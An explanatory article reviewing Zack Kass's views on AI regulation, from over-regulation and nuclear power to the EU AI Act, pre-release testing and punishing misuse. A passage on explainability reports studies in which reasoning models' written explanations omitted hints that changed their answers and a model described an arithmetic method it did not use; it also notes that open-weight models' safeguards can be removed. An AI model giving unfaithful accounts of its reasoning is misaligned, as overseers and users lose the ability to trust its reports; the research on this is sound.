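# Zack Kass on AI regulation and governance

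## Who Zack Kass is and the ideas behind the policy views

Zack Kass is an American adviser, speaker and author who focuses on how people and institutions adopt artificial intelligence (AI). He joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2021 and ran the teams that sold its products to businesses. Since leaving in 2023, he has argued in a book and many interviews that AI could make life cheaper, healthier and freer, and that laws, habits and fears now hold it back more than technical limits do. He still supports some regulation, and wants governments to punish misuse harshly and to care whether AI systems' decisions can be explained.

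### A career in selling AI

In *The Next Renaissance*, Kass (2026) describes his first job at CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that organised people to label data for machine learning. He started by assembling IKEA desks for $28 an hour and went on to build the company's go-to-market organisation, the people who find and keep customers. CrowdFlower turned more than 100,000 text messages from survivors of the 2010 Haiti earthquake into maps for relief workers, and did early content moderation for Facebook and Instagram. Kass moved to Lilt, a translation start-up, in 2017 and to OpenAI in 2021, as one of its first hundred employees and its head of go-to-market. He says he helped raise OpenAI's yearly revenue from $1 million to $2 billion. He had left by 22 September 2023, when Fortune published his commentary *I left OpenAI to support the AI revolution*. He has since worked as a consultant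 and speaker, according to Hello Partner's *Zack Kass, Former-OpenAI, Talks AI Futures & the Wounds of Social Media*.

All of this experience is commercial; he did not build OpenAI's models. *Zack Kass*, the University of Virginia's profile of him as an adjunct professor, puts sales, partnerships and customer success at the centre of his time at OpenAI. "I know how the world adopts AI better than most people," he told the university in August 2023, which fairly describes his expertise. The book describes him as a history student at Berkeley who took "a few computer science courses", but in 2026 he told a podcast host that he had a degree in history and computer science.

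His clients are companies that want to adopt AI. HiCue Speakers' *Zack Kass*, a speakers' bureau page, names Coca-Cola, Morgan Stanley and Amgen among them, and Clayco's *Zack Kass* lists him on the construction firm's board of advisors. *Zack Kass' Book The Next RenAIssance Is Officially Out Today* (2026), from another bureau, BigSpeak, says he has sat in more than 250 boardrooms in three years, while Clayco says more than 500 in five. His clients pay him to solve the problem of slow adoption. That doesn't make him wrong about regulation, but a reader should want outside evidence before accepting his estimate of the harm done by slow adoption.

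### Why Kass expects things to get better

Kass bases his policy views on the argument, made in the book, that human life has improved by nearly every measure over the past hundred years. He cites the statistics site Gapminder for a fall in extreme poverty from 29.5 per cent of the world's people in 1997 to 9.1 per cent in 2017, and notes that yearly deaths have dropped from more than 17 per 1,000 people in 1900 to fewer than eight. Many people in rich countries nevertheless expect their children to be worse off. Kass attributes this pessimism to three biases, which he says films and news reinforce: people overweight threats (negativity bias), prefer what they know (status quo bias) and remember the past as kinder than it was (rosy retrospection). In Info-Tech Research Group's *How AI Will Change Society Forever*, an interview with the host Geoff Nielson, he concluded that people who believe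 this is "the peak of civilization" must show that the world won't improve, and that he doesn't have to prove it will.

The welfare figures are solid, but the step from them to AI is much weaker, because an average over a century is poor evidence about any one technology. Kass's favourite comparison illustrates the problem. He likens the present to the late Middle Ages, when plague killed close to half of Europe and the Renaissance followed. A European who expected improvement on the eve of the plague would have been right in the long run, and Kass points out that the workers who survived could demand higher wages and more freedom. But a great many people died before conditions improved. The list of biases is similarly limited, because it can explain why fear of new machines is common without showing that a given fear is mistaken.

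In *Should You Be Scared of AI?*, a Young and Profiting podcast interview with Hala Taha, Kass conceded that people in towns left out of the digital economy, and young people raised on social media, have good reason to be wary of technology companies' next promise. He called that "an honest, very reasonable concern".

The other background idea is unmetered intelligence, Kass's term for machine intelligence so cheap and plentiful that people use it like water or electricity. He dates the idea to 2021. The idea is only about access. He told Taha that unmetered intelligence will not make anyone brilliant, just as a gym membership does not make anyone fit. He made the same point in *Zack Kass on today's AI-driven renaissance*, an interview for the compliance news site GRIP: "Abundance is morally neutral." If he is right that capability will soon be abundant, the limiting factor will be what people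 choose to do with it and what they allow, which is the subject of the rest of his framework.

### Two thresholds and the gap between them

Kass distinguishes the technological threshold, which is what a machine is able to do, from the societal threshold, which is what people want a machine to do. Both definitions were on his slides for a March 2025 keynote, also titled *The Next Renaissance*. A February 2025 listing, Metacast's *Former OpenAI Exec Reveals How AI Will Make You More Human*, describes him explaining them with self-driving cars, so the distinction is part of his standard material. In McKinsey's *How AI could redefine progress and potential*, a 2026 interview about the book, he called the space between the thresholds the adoption gap and widened the societal threshold to include what we want technology to do "or what we let it do".

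That small addition matters because not wanting something is often different from not allowing it. Somebody who dislikes driverless taxis can refuse to ride in one, whereas a law against them decides the matter for everybody, including people who would have liked a ride. Because Kass uses one term for both, he can move from a poll about feelings to a complaint about policy without saying so, and his listeners have to notice the change themselves.

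Kass explains the gap with a story about elevators. As he told it to Taha, Elisha Otis showed a new "people mover" at the World's Fair in 1854, with a catch that held the car if the rope broke. Owners of tall buildings bought it, but by 1855 they were asking for their money back because nobody dared to get in. So the company put a mirror in each car to distract riders, added music, and hired an operator to stand at a lever, though Kass says the machine did not need one. People began to ride, even though none of these changes made the elevator safer.

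Kass gives no source for this story, and it is best read as a parable, since the telephone on which those owners might have called was still two decades away. It assumes that the elevator was safe and the public was wrong, in which case people only needed reassurance. But when nobody yet knows whether a machine is safe, the mirror and the music could persuade people to use something dangerous. An adoption gap is therefore not enough to show that the public is mistaken, because someone also has to establish that the machine works.

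Self-driving cars are the case where Kass thinks this is already settled. He told Taha that 45,000 people die on American roads each year, 7,000 of them children, and 1.3 million worldwide, and that the obvious remedy "polls at about 35% approval". He offered three explanations:

- People love to control machines. His evidence is Autopia, a Disneyland ride on which small children steer go-karts along a cement track at about two miles an hour. Kass says it has been the park's most popular ride for ages three to eight since it opened.
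- Few people know how good the cars have become, since the technology has improved faster than its reputation.
- People have great tolerance for human failure and none for machine failure. Over a million road deaths a year pass as normal, he said, and one car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, swerving into the wrong lane brings an international outcry.

The numbers are Kass's own, and he named no source for any of them. He went from citing 35 per cent approval to saying that 35 per cent of people are "excited", though many people would happily permit things that don't excite them. His remark that the cars will save 7,000 children's lives holds only if they replace every human driver and prevent every one of those deaths. He also cited no study for his statement that Waymo's cars are "multiple standard deviations safer than most drivers". His argument could still hold with much smaller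 figures, because it requires only that the cars crash clearly less often than human drivers do.

Taha herself was an awkward example for him. She lives in Austin, where Waymos operate, and finds them "really dumb". She thinks they are always about to hit somebody and chooses an Uber when she can. She may well be misjudging the risk, but she has watched the cars, so ignorance of them doesn't fully explain her distrust.

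Kass partly defends the public's lower tolerance for machine error. He said people treat a machine's error as a sign that something is wrong with the whole system, and that this strictness is why buildings stay up and planes stay in the air. The strictness also makes sense because a software fault may be present in every car that runs the same version, while a drunk driver is only one driver. Kass needs to say roughly how much safer than a person a machine should be before the public accepts it, but he did not do so with Taha or McKinsey. Without that threshold, it is unclear whether he is criticizing timid regulators or praising good engineers when he says of tolerance that "we have none for machine failure".

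Kass also does not want the gap closed everywhere. He often asks people at dinner where they would stop if they could automate everything in their lives, and they tend to name cooking, exercise and putting their children to bed. He used their answers to distinguish vicious friction, such as walking two miles for clean water, from virtuous friction, such as drilling a well with a parent. He told McKinsey he was not sure it was "right" to have household robots wash dishes. So part of the societal threshold is a matter of taste and values, and Kass does not object to people refusing automation on those grounds.

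The threshold can also fall. Kass told GRIP that his greatest fear is that people "sleepwalk into a future we didn't choose", and he expects a severe backlash if the cost of living stays high and no cures for terrible diseases arrive. On that view, the AI industry will lose permission it already has if it doesn't deliver ordinary benefits.

### The costs he lists and the conditions he sets

Kass has listed the dangers of AI several times, and the list has varied. In an interview with Business Insider, apparently from January 2024, he named four: idiocracy, identity displacement, misalignment and bad actors. The book has a chapter on five "costs": misaligned superintelligence, empowered bad acting, idiocracy, dehumanization and identity displacement.

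Kass uses "idiocracy" to mean that people hand their thinking over to machines and live quite comfortably without it. Identity displacement is people losing their sense of who they are as their work keeps changing, which he thinks will hurt more than lost wages. He likes to point out that Miller and Smith are common surnames because families once named themselves after their jobs. Misaligned superintelligence would be a machine that is more capable than people and pursues goals they do not share. Bad acting is mainly the harm that one person with cheap tools can do.

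Misalignment seems to be the risk that troubles him least. His slides for the financial firm AssetMark in March 2026, another deck called *The Next Renaissance*, list idiocracy, dehumanization, bad acting and displacement as downsides, but not misalignment. He told McKinsey that "we're pretty good at alignment", that the real difficulty is disagreement over which values a machine should follow, and that bad acting worried him most. He gave no evidence in that interview for his confidence about alignment. That confidence matters because someone who doubted it would want different laws.

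Kass devotes another chapter of the book to four conditions for a good outcome: resource access, explainability, alignment and safety, and governance. Explainability means that a system can show how it reached a decision. Kass told McKinsey that without it, everything might work and nobody would know why, until people found that it had been working for the wrong reasons. Although he criticizes politicians at length, he considers governance necessary for a good future.

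Comparing the lists helps explain his policy views. Laws mostly can't address idiocracy, dehumanization and identity displacement, and for those he prescribes changes in how people live: going outside, learning how to learn, and looking after the local school. Bad acting is a matter for criminal law, and his views on it are severe.

### How to date and weigh the record

Most of what Kass has said about policy comes from conversations with friendly hosts, and a proposal he made in only one of them is just a remark. His written work includes the book and two Fortune pieces, the 2023 commentary and one on automation and identity that Fortune's *Zack Kass* dates to 23 January 2026. He also wrote a paper on jobs that the law reserves for people, *Illegal Automation*, which he described to Taha as "very unpopular". He told Taha that he wished he had written some chapters of even the book better.

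Several of the interviews are undated. The best clue to the date of the Business Insider interview is a sceptical write-up, *Former OpenAI Exec Predicts AI Could Be Last Thing Humans Ever Invent*, in which Al-Sibai writes that Kass left OpenAI "last fall", so the write-up dates from 2024. Kass also appeared on SuperDataScience's *Unmetered Intelligence is Heralding the Next Renaissance, with Zack Kass* during his book tour, and Nielson interviewed him a second time for Info-Tech Research Group, partly about bad actors with few resources.

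| Date | Source | Form | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2023 | Kass, Fortune commentary | Written by Kass | Printed date |
| Apparently January 2024 | Business Insider | Interview | "Last fall" in Al-Sibai |
| Probably June 2025 | Info-Tech Research Group, first interview | Video interview | Estimate from the conversation |
| 13 January 2026 | Kass, the book | Written by Kass | BigSpeak |
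| 2026 | McKinsey | Edited interview | Calls the book new |
| 17 March 2026 | SuperDataScience | Podcast | Episode date |
| May 2026 | GRIP | Written interview | Puts an April 2026 AI release "last month" |
| About May 2026 | Young and Profiting | Podcast | Events Kass mentions |

Kass has changed how he describes himself. In 2024 he told Business Insider that he had settled on being "the voice of the counter-narrative", against doom and gloom. When Taha asked two years later whether he was an AI optimist, he said he had stopped using the term and now considered himself "a very accomplished and credible realist". The new label should not be taken too seriously. "Lead with Optimism" is one of the book's four principles, and the March 2026 slides include the line "Optimism is not naive", a point he repeated to GRIP that May.

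## Why Kass warns against over-regulation

Kass's optimism depends on governments letting people build and use AI. He has said that too little computing power, too little energy, or over-regulation could stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In SmartBrief's *Could AI make work more human?*, an interview online by May 2024, he described AGI as the stage at which models might make scientific breakthroughs on their own. He also argued that without some optimism to offset the fear, people might squander the technology or regulate it away.

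The reasoning behind the warning is scattered across several interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People fear new machines and refuse useful ones.
2. A restrictive rule that comes out of that fear can last for decades.
3. Delay has a real cost, but few people notice it, because nobody can point to the patient whom a missing cure would have saved.
4. So policy should lean towards letting people build.

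Other sceptics of regulation share Kass's worry that bad rules could last. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". But Kass doesn't think every rule would hold. He told Young and Profiting that curing cancer or a neurodegenerative disease could save AI's reputation, because "even the policymakers can't stop that". In another 2026 podcast, *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*, he told Eric Jorgenson that people would riot if a cure existed and they couldn't get it. If he is right, bad rules survive mainly where nobody sees the harm they do.

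His main evidence for costs of that kind is how prices have changed. He told Young and Profiting that housing, healthcare and education have become 280 per cent more expensive in thirty years, while a television that once cost $10,000 now costs $100, and he blames policy for the difference. But some of the difference arises because teaching and nursing take about as many hours as they ever did, so they become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, regardless of the law.

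Housing is his better case, though one of his numbers is wrong. He said Americans built 18 million homes in the 1980s, 17 million in the 1990s and 6 million in the 2000s, but builders started about 15 million in the 2000s. He wants easier permits and taller buildings, but he also wants a tax on second homes, and he told Jorgenson, "I'm not a libertarian."

### The nuclear comparison

Kass's main historical example is nuclear power. He told SmartBrief that after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, people said "Shut it all down", and the world spent the next thirty years "burning trillions of tons of coal". He told Jorgenson that "we decided on a policy basis we didn't want" nuclear power, and he has also said that policy made it "effectively illegal".

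The coal figure is too high. The world burns roughly eight billion tonnes a year, so thirty years of it comes to less than a quarter of a trillion. But Kass is right that coal kills more people than nuclear power. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts coal at 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting accidents and air pollution, and nuclear at about 0.03. (A terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.) The nuclear rate assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima, and some people would put Chernobyl's toll much higher. But even if nuclear deaths were ten times as high, coal would still be more than eighty times as deadly.

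At those death rates, coal plants would have killed about 2.4 million people generating the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants produced between 1965 and 2021. The coal rate comes from European power stations with good pollution controls, so Our World in Data suggests that the global rate could be four to nine times higher. A country that gave up reactors for coal had many more deaths from air pollution, and most of the people who died never knew the cause.

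It is less clear whether regulation stopped the reactors. "Effectively illegal" is too strong for the United States, where construction has begun on two nuclear projects since the 1990s. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated price of the other, the Vogtle expansion in Georgia, rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, but both its reactors have since opened. Americans also kept their old reactors after the accidents rather than shutting everything down. Nuclear power's share of US electricity peaked at 23 per cent in 1995 and was still about 20 per cent in 2019. They mostly stopped building new reactors, which had become ruinously expensive.

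Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to find out why in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Across 107 American plants, they found that the cost of building one more than doubled each time national nuclear capacity doubled, although engineers had expected practice to make plants cheaper. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor design they modelled did not change in those years. A government cost database lists many new safety rules among the causes, along with rework, repeated design changes and low worker morale.

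To separate these causes, they studied the plant's containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site. Research and redesign accounted for about another 30 per cent, and most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons. Building crews spent three-quarters of their scheduled hours unproductively, often because materials or tools hadn't arrived.

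The 30 per cent figure may overstate or understate the effect of safety rules on a plant's cost. It covers a building that made up only 3 to 4 per cent of that cost. It also leaves out the rules' indirect effects. Engineers redesigned the shell partly for safety, and constant rule changes may have worn down morale. Chandler (2020) called changes in safety regulation "only one of numerous factors" in his summary for MIT's news office, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*.

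Others give policy more of the blame. The Breakthrough Institute's 2024 essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* argues that the rise in American costs was never inevitable, because several other countries avoided it. That is good evidence that Americans could have done better, but policy here includes more than safety rules. A government can also decide how many reactors to order, whether to stick to one design and who trains the welders. American construction costs were also already climbing before Three Mile Island, which weakens Kass's account. Fear and regulation probably did much of the damage, but not all of it, and lighter regulation alone would not have produced the abundant energy he describes.

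There is a more basic problem with applying the lesson to AI. Deaths per terawatt-hour is an average over past accidents, and it only helps if the record includes the worst one. For example, without the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao Dam, hydropower's death rate is 0.04, about the same as nuclear's. Including that failure, which killed about 171,000 people, raises the rate about thirtyfold, to 1.3.

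AI's short record does not include the events that worry people most. Kass told McKinsey that he worries about individuals producing bioweapons and about "catastrophic events that could really set progress back". Anyone who sees even a small chance of such events cannot settle the matter by pointing to chatbots' safety so far. The nuclear comparison therefore works best for technologies such as driverless cars or software that reads medical scans, where a failure hurts a limited number of people and investigators can count the injuries. It is much weaker for the most capable models, which a rule aimed at AGI would cover.

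### Illegal automation

By 2026 Kass was talking less about laws that might stop AGI and more about laws that stop people from using existing AI. He said on Young and Profiting that he was about to publish a paper called *The Diminishing Model Returns Theory*, which argues that at some point the next great model will not matter to anyone because society will still be adapting to the last one. He said much of that adaptation will consist of politicians deciding what people may automate.

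Kass's earlier paper, *Illegal Automation*, is about jobs that the law already bars anyone from automating. In the interview, he said there are 1.5 million such jobs in the United States and 7 million in Europe, but he didn't explain how he had counted them. These numbers are smaller than his tone suggests. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so 1.5 million is about 1% of them. About a fifth of American workers need a licence of some kind, so he must be using a narrow definition, perhaps counting only jobs that the law closes to machines altogether.

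Kass accepts that politicians pass such rules to protect workers, and called that "totally fair", but he thinks everyone ends up paying for everyone else's protection. He gave the example of contact lenses, and said ophthalmologists are a "cartel" that has made eye tests hard to automate and therefore expensive. He didn't name a particular law. Besides working out a prescription, the examiner looks for glaucoma and other diseases that the patient hasn't noticed. A machine may well come to do that better, but a fair comparison would cover the whole examination.

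In an earlier interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Kass argued more broadly that AI will bring fierce price competition nearly everywhere except where governments protect monopolies and small groups of firms. His example was drugs, which he said a discoverer can control for seven years. The example isn't a very good match for the eye doctors, because governments grant drug companies a temporary monopoly to pay for research that might otherwise not happen, and an optician's licence has no such purpose.

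Kass also told Jorgenson that the first jobs to go will be those with the least political cover and the weakest unions, whatever the machines do best. In his account, software engineers are exposed because they got rich so quickly that they never bothered to unionise, while dock workers have won a guarantee of four years without automation. That guarantee is a contract between a union and employers, not a law. He told McKinsey that people who lose their work will ask why others have kept theirs, and the answer will be "Because a politician said it can't be."

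*Human by Law*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, suggests that such rules are common. Licences are the most obvious kind, but laws also require a person to approve a decision, be on site, hear an appeal, certify a system or bear the liability. AEI gives the example of a licensing rule in North Carolina, where a federal court upheld a restriction on drone operators because their maps and models counted as surveying, which only licensed surveyors may do.

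That case closely fits half of Kass's argument, because the rule protected an established trade from a cheaper method. But the drone operators were also people, so the law was keeping out unlicensed competitors whether or not they used machines.

The other rules on AEI's list are harder to dismiss as protection for incumbents. If a program turns down someone's benefits claim, a right to have a person hear the appeal protects the claimant, and a named official who bears the liability has a reason to check the program's work. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has argued for a corresponding right to an automated decision where machines decide more accurately or fairly than people. The two rights can coexist, but neither justifies paying a person to sign whatever the computer produces, since that adds a salary without adding any judgement. Kass's total of 1.5 million would be much more informative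 if he had split it between jobs where the person still catches mistakes and jobs where the person only holds the licence.

### Europe and the question of who pays

Kass's main current example of over-regulation is the European Union's AI Act, which he called "very punitive" on Young and Profiting. He argues that Europe has made developers liable for what their models do, which sounds like a way to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to account. Only companies of that size can carry the risk, in his view, so open-source developers stop building. As a result, he said, "there is no serious lab in Europe".

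The first step confuses two laws. The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it doesn't give injured people a claim to compensation from a model's maker. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses free and open-source models from the documentation and information duties unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those very large models must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a model's maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't cover models developed solely for scientific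 research.

The Product Liability Directive covers compensation. It applies from 9 December 2026, some months after Kass gave the interview, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, so a university group or a hobbyist who gives a model away should be exempt. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers is less likely to be, so Kass's worry has some basis in that case.

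The obvious test is Mistral, a Paris company that has released open-weight models since 2023 and continued to do so after the Act's duties for model makers began to apply in August 2025. Kass attributed this to "French special provisions", but the Act has none. The French government did press for lighter duties during the negotiations, but the resulting open-source exemption is available to everyone.

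It is also hard to blame the Act for Europe's lack of large labs, because American companies were already far ahead before it became law in 2024. It is reasonable to suspect that the Act put off investors before it took effect, and that its paperwork is a greater burden for a firm of ten people than for a firm of thousands. But Kass's argument needs evidence that developers gave up because of the Act, and he did not name one who had.

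Kass defends his alternative with an analogy to chemicals. If the law holds manufacturers responsible for all the harm their chemicals do, he said, nobody will dare to experiment, so it should usually go after the people who use them inappropriately. The Erin Brockovich case fits this approach, though he cited it as an example of making the manufacturer pay. Pacific Gas and Electric, which paid the residents of Hinkley, California, did not make the chromium that got into their water. It used the chromium in its cooling towers and let the waste seep into the ground.

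The case shows that holding users responsible can work when the user is a large company that knew what it was doing and could afford to pay. It works less well for asbestos, which harmed people who installed it just as the makers intended. It also offers little to the victims of the person Kass fears most, who has no money and may have used somebody else's model to do enormous damage. Punishing that person might deter the next one, but it would not compensate anybody or give the model's maker a reason to be more careful.

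Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in many AI companies, including Mistral, takes a position close to Kass's, that regulation should cover the use of AI and not its development. This position suits companies that build models, but it does much less to address Kass's own complaint about illegal automation, because licences and requirements for human approval already regulate use.

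David Sacks, the technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, has instead leaned towards product liability. This isn't necessarily hostile to the industry, because liability applies only after something has gone wrong. A developer can release a model without asking permission first, which is what Kass wants for builders. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what a court will call a defect.

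Kass abandons the rule about users when he talks about social media. He said on Young and Profiting that after watching Mark Zuckerberg and the head of Instagram tell Congress that a child who stares at the app for nine hours a day isn't addicted, he decided that both "could be tried in The Hague". He was exaggerating, but he clearly wants the makers to answer for the harm. He also told Jorgenson that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had "done God's work" in the campaign against social media, including its legal victories on banning phones in schools. The bans restrict a popular technology, and Kass regrets that they came too late for many children.

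Kass could reconcile the two views by distinguishing intended use from misuse. A child scrolling through Instagram is using it as its designers meant, whereas a fraudster who clones somebody's voice is misusing a tool, so it would be consistent to pursue the designer in the first case and the fraudster in the second. Kass has not put it that way. If he did, his position would be close to the European directive he seems to have been complaining about, which judges a product partly by how people can be expected to use it and lets them claim compensation for medically recognised harm to their mental health.

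## What Kass wants governments to oversee and punish

Kass wants governments to oversee AI and punish people who misuse it, though he criticizes policymakers more often than he asks them for anything.

### Checking models before release

In the early 2024 Business Insider interview, Kass said he expected that by 2025 or 2026 a congressional committee would want to review every released model for alignment. He seemed to accept the idea, but he was predicting such reviews rather than proposing them. His forecast doesn't specify which models would count, what the reviewers would test or whether they could stop a release.

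Some members of Congress came to want something similar. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House hearing in 2025 that AI from either America or China "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. But Congress has not set up a review. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and 18 colleagues were still asking the Speaker to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In their letter, which Casar's office quoted in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), they complained that Congress had "so far completely failed to respond".

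The White House has gone further than Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch, but companies take part voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers more open about safety. California's law requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. The Trump administration has pushed to limit state rules, a policy that Democrats challenged at a January 2026 hearing covered by Scientific American. Kass was therefore about right on when politicians would become interested, but wrong that Congress would take the lead.

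The industry has also changed its mind, in both directions. In 2023 Senate testimony, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* discusses this reversal.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, moved the other way. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that nobody understood the dangers well enough to write good tests into law, so Anthropic supported disclosure instead. In June 2026, after an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had turned out to pose serious cybersecurity risks, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wants the government to treat the most powerful models as it treats aeroplanes:

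- Outside testers would examine every model above a set amount of training computation. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse a release if the testers found an unacceptable risk, but only for one of those four reasons.
- The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

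Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic can afford tests that a smaller competitor might struggle to pay for. But this list avoids a difficulty with the review Kass predicted. A committee that certified models as aligned would have to decide whose values they should follow, and people disagree about values, as Kass reminded McKinsey. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't require that decision.

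Kass and Amodei are closer on how people use AI. Amodei worries that drug regulators will be too slow to handle the medicines AI helps to discover, and Kass complains about the same kind of delay.

### Reporting what AI does to work

Kass has also suggested that companies report every year on the economic impact of their AI adoption. This may not be a priority for him, since he did not mention it in his 2026 interviews with McKinsey and GRIP, which both covered work and adoption. A useful report would show how many jobs the company had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI, how pay had changed, and how many people it had retrained. Because Kass cares so much about the cost of living, it should also show whether customers were paying less.

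Federal law doesn't require such a report. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a similar requirement in November 2025 in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would make large companies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or decided not to replace because of AI. New York State already asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the early months none of them said yes.

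Kass himself has given a good reason to distrust what companies report. He told Young and Profiting that "AI washing" was inevitable, and suggested that Jack Dorsey had blamed AI for layoffs at the payments company Block because it sounded better than admitting to hiring too many people, though he conceded that he hadn't looked at Block's filings. So executives may credit AI when talking to investors but leave it out of government forms. A company's report would also miss people who were never on its payroll, such as a freelance translator whose clients have switched to a machine. Amodei instead asks for better official statistics, because governments have data that companies lack, and this seems more promising.

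### Explaining a refused loan

Kass gave his fullest account of explainability in his second interview with Nielson, Digital Disruption's *Ex-OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, from about June 2025. When a bank turns you down for a loan, he said, the problem is often that "you have no idea why". He doesn't think people are very good at explaining themselves. Somebody might dislike you because you look like a friend who betrayed them, without ever admitting it or even knowing it. He thinks a machine would be biased too, but it could show how it reached its decision, and people could then reject the decision.

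American borrowers already have some of what he wants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. These duties apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

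But the reasons can be very short. A lender may write that the applicant's income was too low for the amount requested, without saying how much would have been enough. A model's explanation could include that figure, or show that the applicant would have been approved after paying off one credit card.

A model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into test questions and looking at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how another Claude model added 36 and 59. It estimated the total and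 worked out the last digit separately, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Both experiments used models that are well out of date, and newer ones may be more reliable. But the results look a lot like the human habit that Kass wanted machines to fix. A lender can better get the explainability he wants by running the same application through a program again with a higher income and seeing whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a loan officer's memory. Kass told McKinsey that AI should bring more explainability "as long as we require it in the model". He did not say who should require it or what would count as an explanation.

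He would also use machines in the courts, within limits. He told Digital Disruption that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, could do a much better job than most small-claims judges, and do it instantly. He ruled out automating criminal courts, where he wants machines only to make rulings easier to explain. He complains that trials take far too long and that sentences vary in ways "no one can make sense of".

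Models have improved so much since then that incompetence is no longer the best objection to automating small claims. A stronger one is that it is unclear what the machine should do when a landlord and a tenant disagree about a deposit and neither has documents, or who should hear the loser's appeal. The American Arbitration Association began offering a cautious version in November 2025, with an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing and a human arbitrator who checks the result.

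### Punishing people who misuse AI

Kass is much more forceful about crime. He fears the low-resource bad actor, someone with little money or help who can now do enormous damage. He told Digital Disruption that Ukraine's drone attack inside Russia on 1 June 2025 showed that others could now do the same, perhaps a small country or "a jerk" in a garage. Open-weight models add to this worry because people can remove their safeguards. A speaker at a House hearing covered by Tech Policy Press warned that this could put "the most dangerous knowledge on earth" in the wrong hands.

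Kass estimates that about 9 per cent of people are ill-intentioned. In the 2025 interview, he divided them into the 4 per cent who are psychopaths and another 4 or 5 per cent who have worked out how to profit from crime. When he later spoke to McKinsey, he called them "Agent Nero" and everyone else "Agent Zero" or "Agent Hero". He gave no source for the estimate on either occasion.

Kass's figure for psychopaths is defensible but high. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined earlier studies and estimated 4.5 per cent, but the studies that used the standard clinical checklist gave only 1.2 per cent. Many people with psychopathic traits never commit a serious crime. Nine per cent of Americans would be about 30 million people, but Kass's argument requires only one person who can make a bioweapon.

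Kass wants governments to frighten offenders. "Exceptional punishment is terrifying, and it works," he told GRIP. He said most offenders weigh what they might gain against what they might suffer, so governments should "make the math stop working".

The expected punishment, however, depends on both the length of the sentence and the chance of getting caught. If police catch one online fraudster in a thousand, a 25-year sentence works out at about nine days in prison for the average fraudster. Doubling either the sentence or the share of fraudsters caught would add another nine days, but real offenders don't treat the two alike. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, concluded in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. One reason is that criminals know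 little about the sentences for particular crimes.

That evidence favours the other remedy Kass offered GRIP, better technology for fighting cybercrime, because software that traces scammers would raise the chance of catching them. He doesn't claim that threats work on everyone, and said of psychopaths in the 2025 interview, "honestly, I don't know what to do."

Kass's model for exceptional punishment is a Florida law. He told GRIP that under it, anyone caught trying to steal from a senior citizen with technology is extradited to Florida and faces up to 25 years. He didn't name the law, and his description doesn't match the state's main statutes on exploiting older people. Those cover theft with or without technology, and the maximum sentence rises with the amount, from 5 years for less than $10,000 to 15 years for amounts up to $50,000 and 30 years above that. Florida can fairly easily get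 a suspect back from another U.S. state, but it has much less hope of reaching one in a scam compound in Myanmar, because extradition from abroad depends on the federal government and the other country's cooperation.

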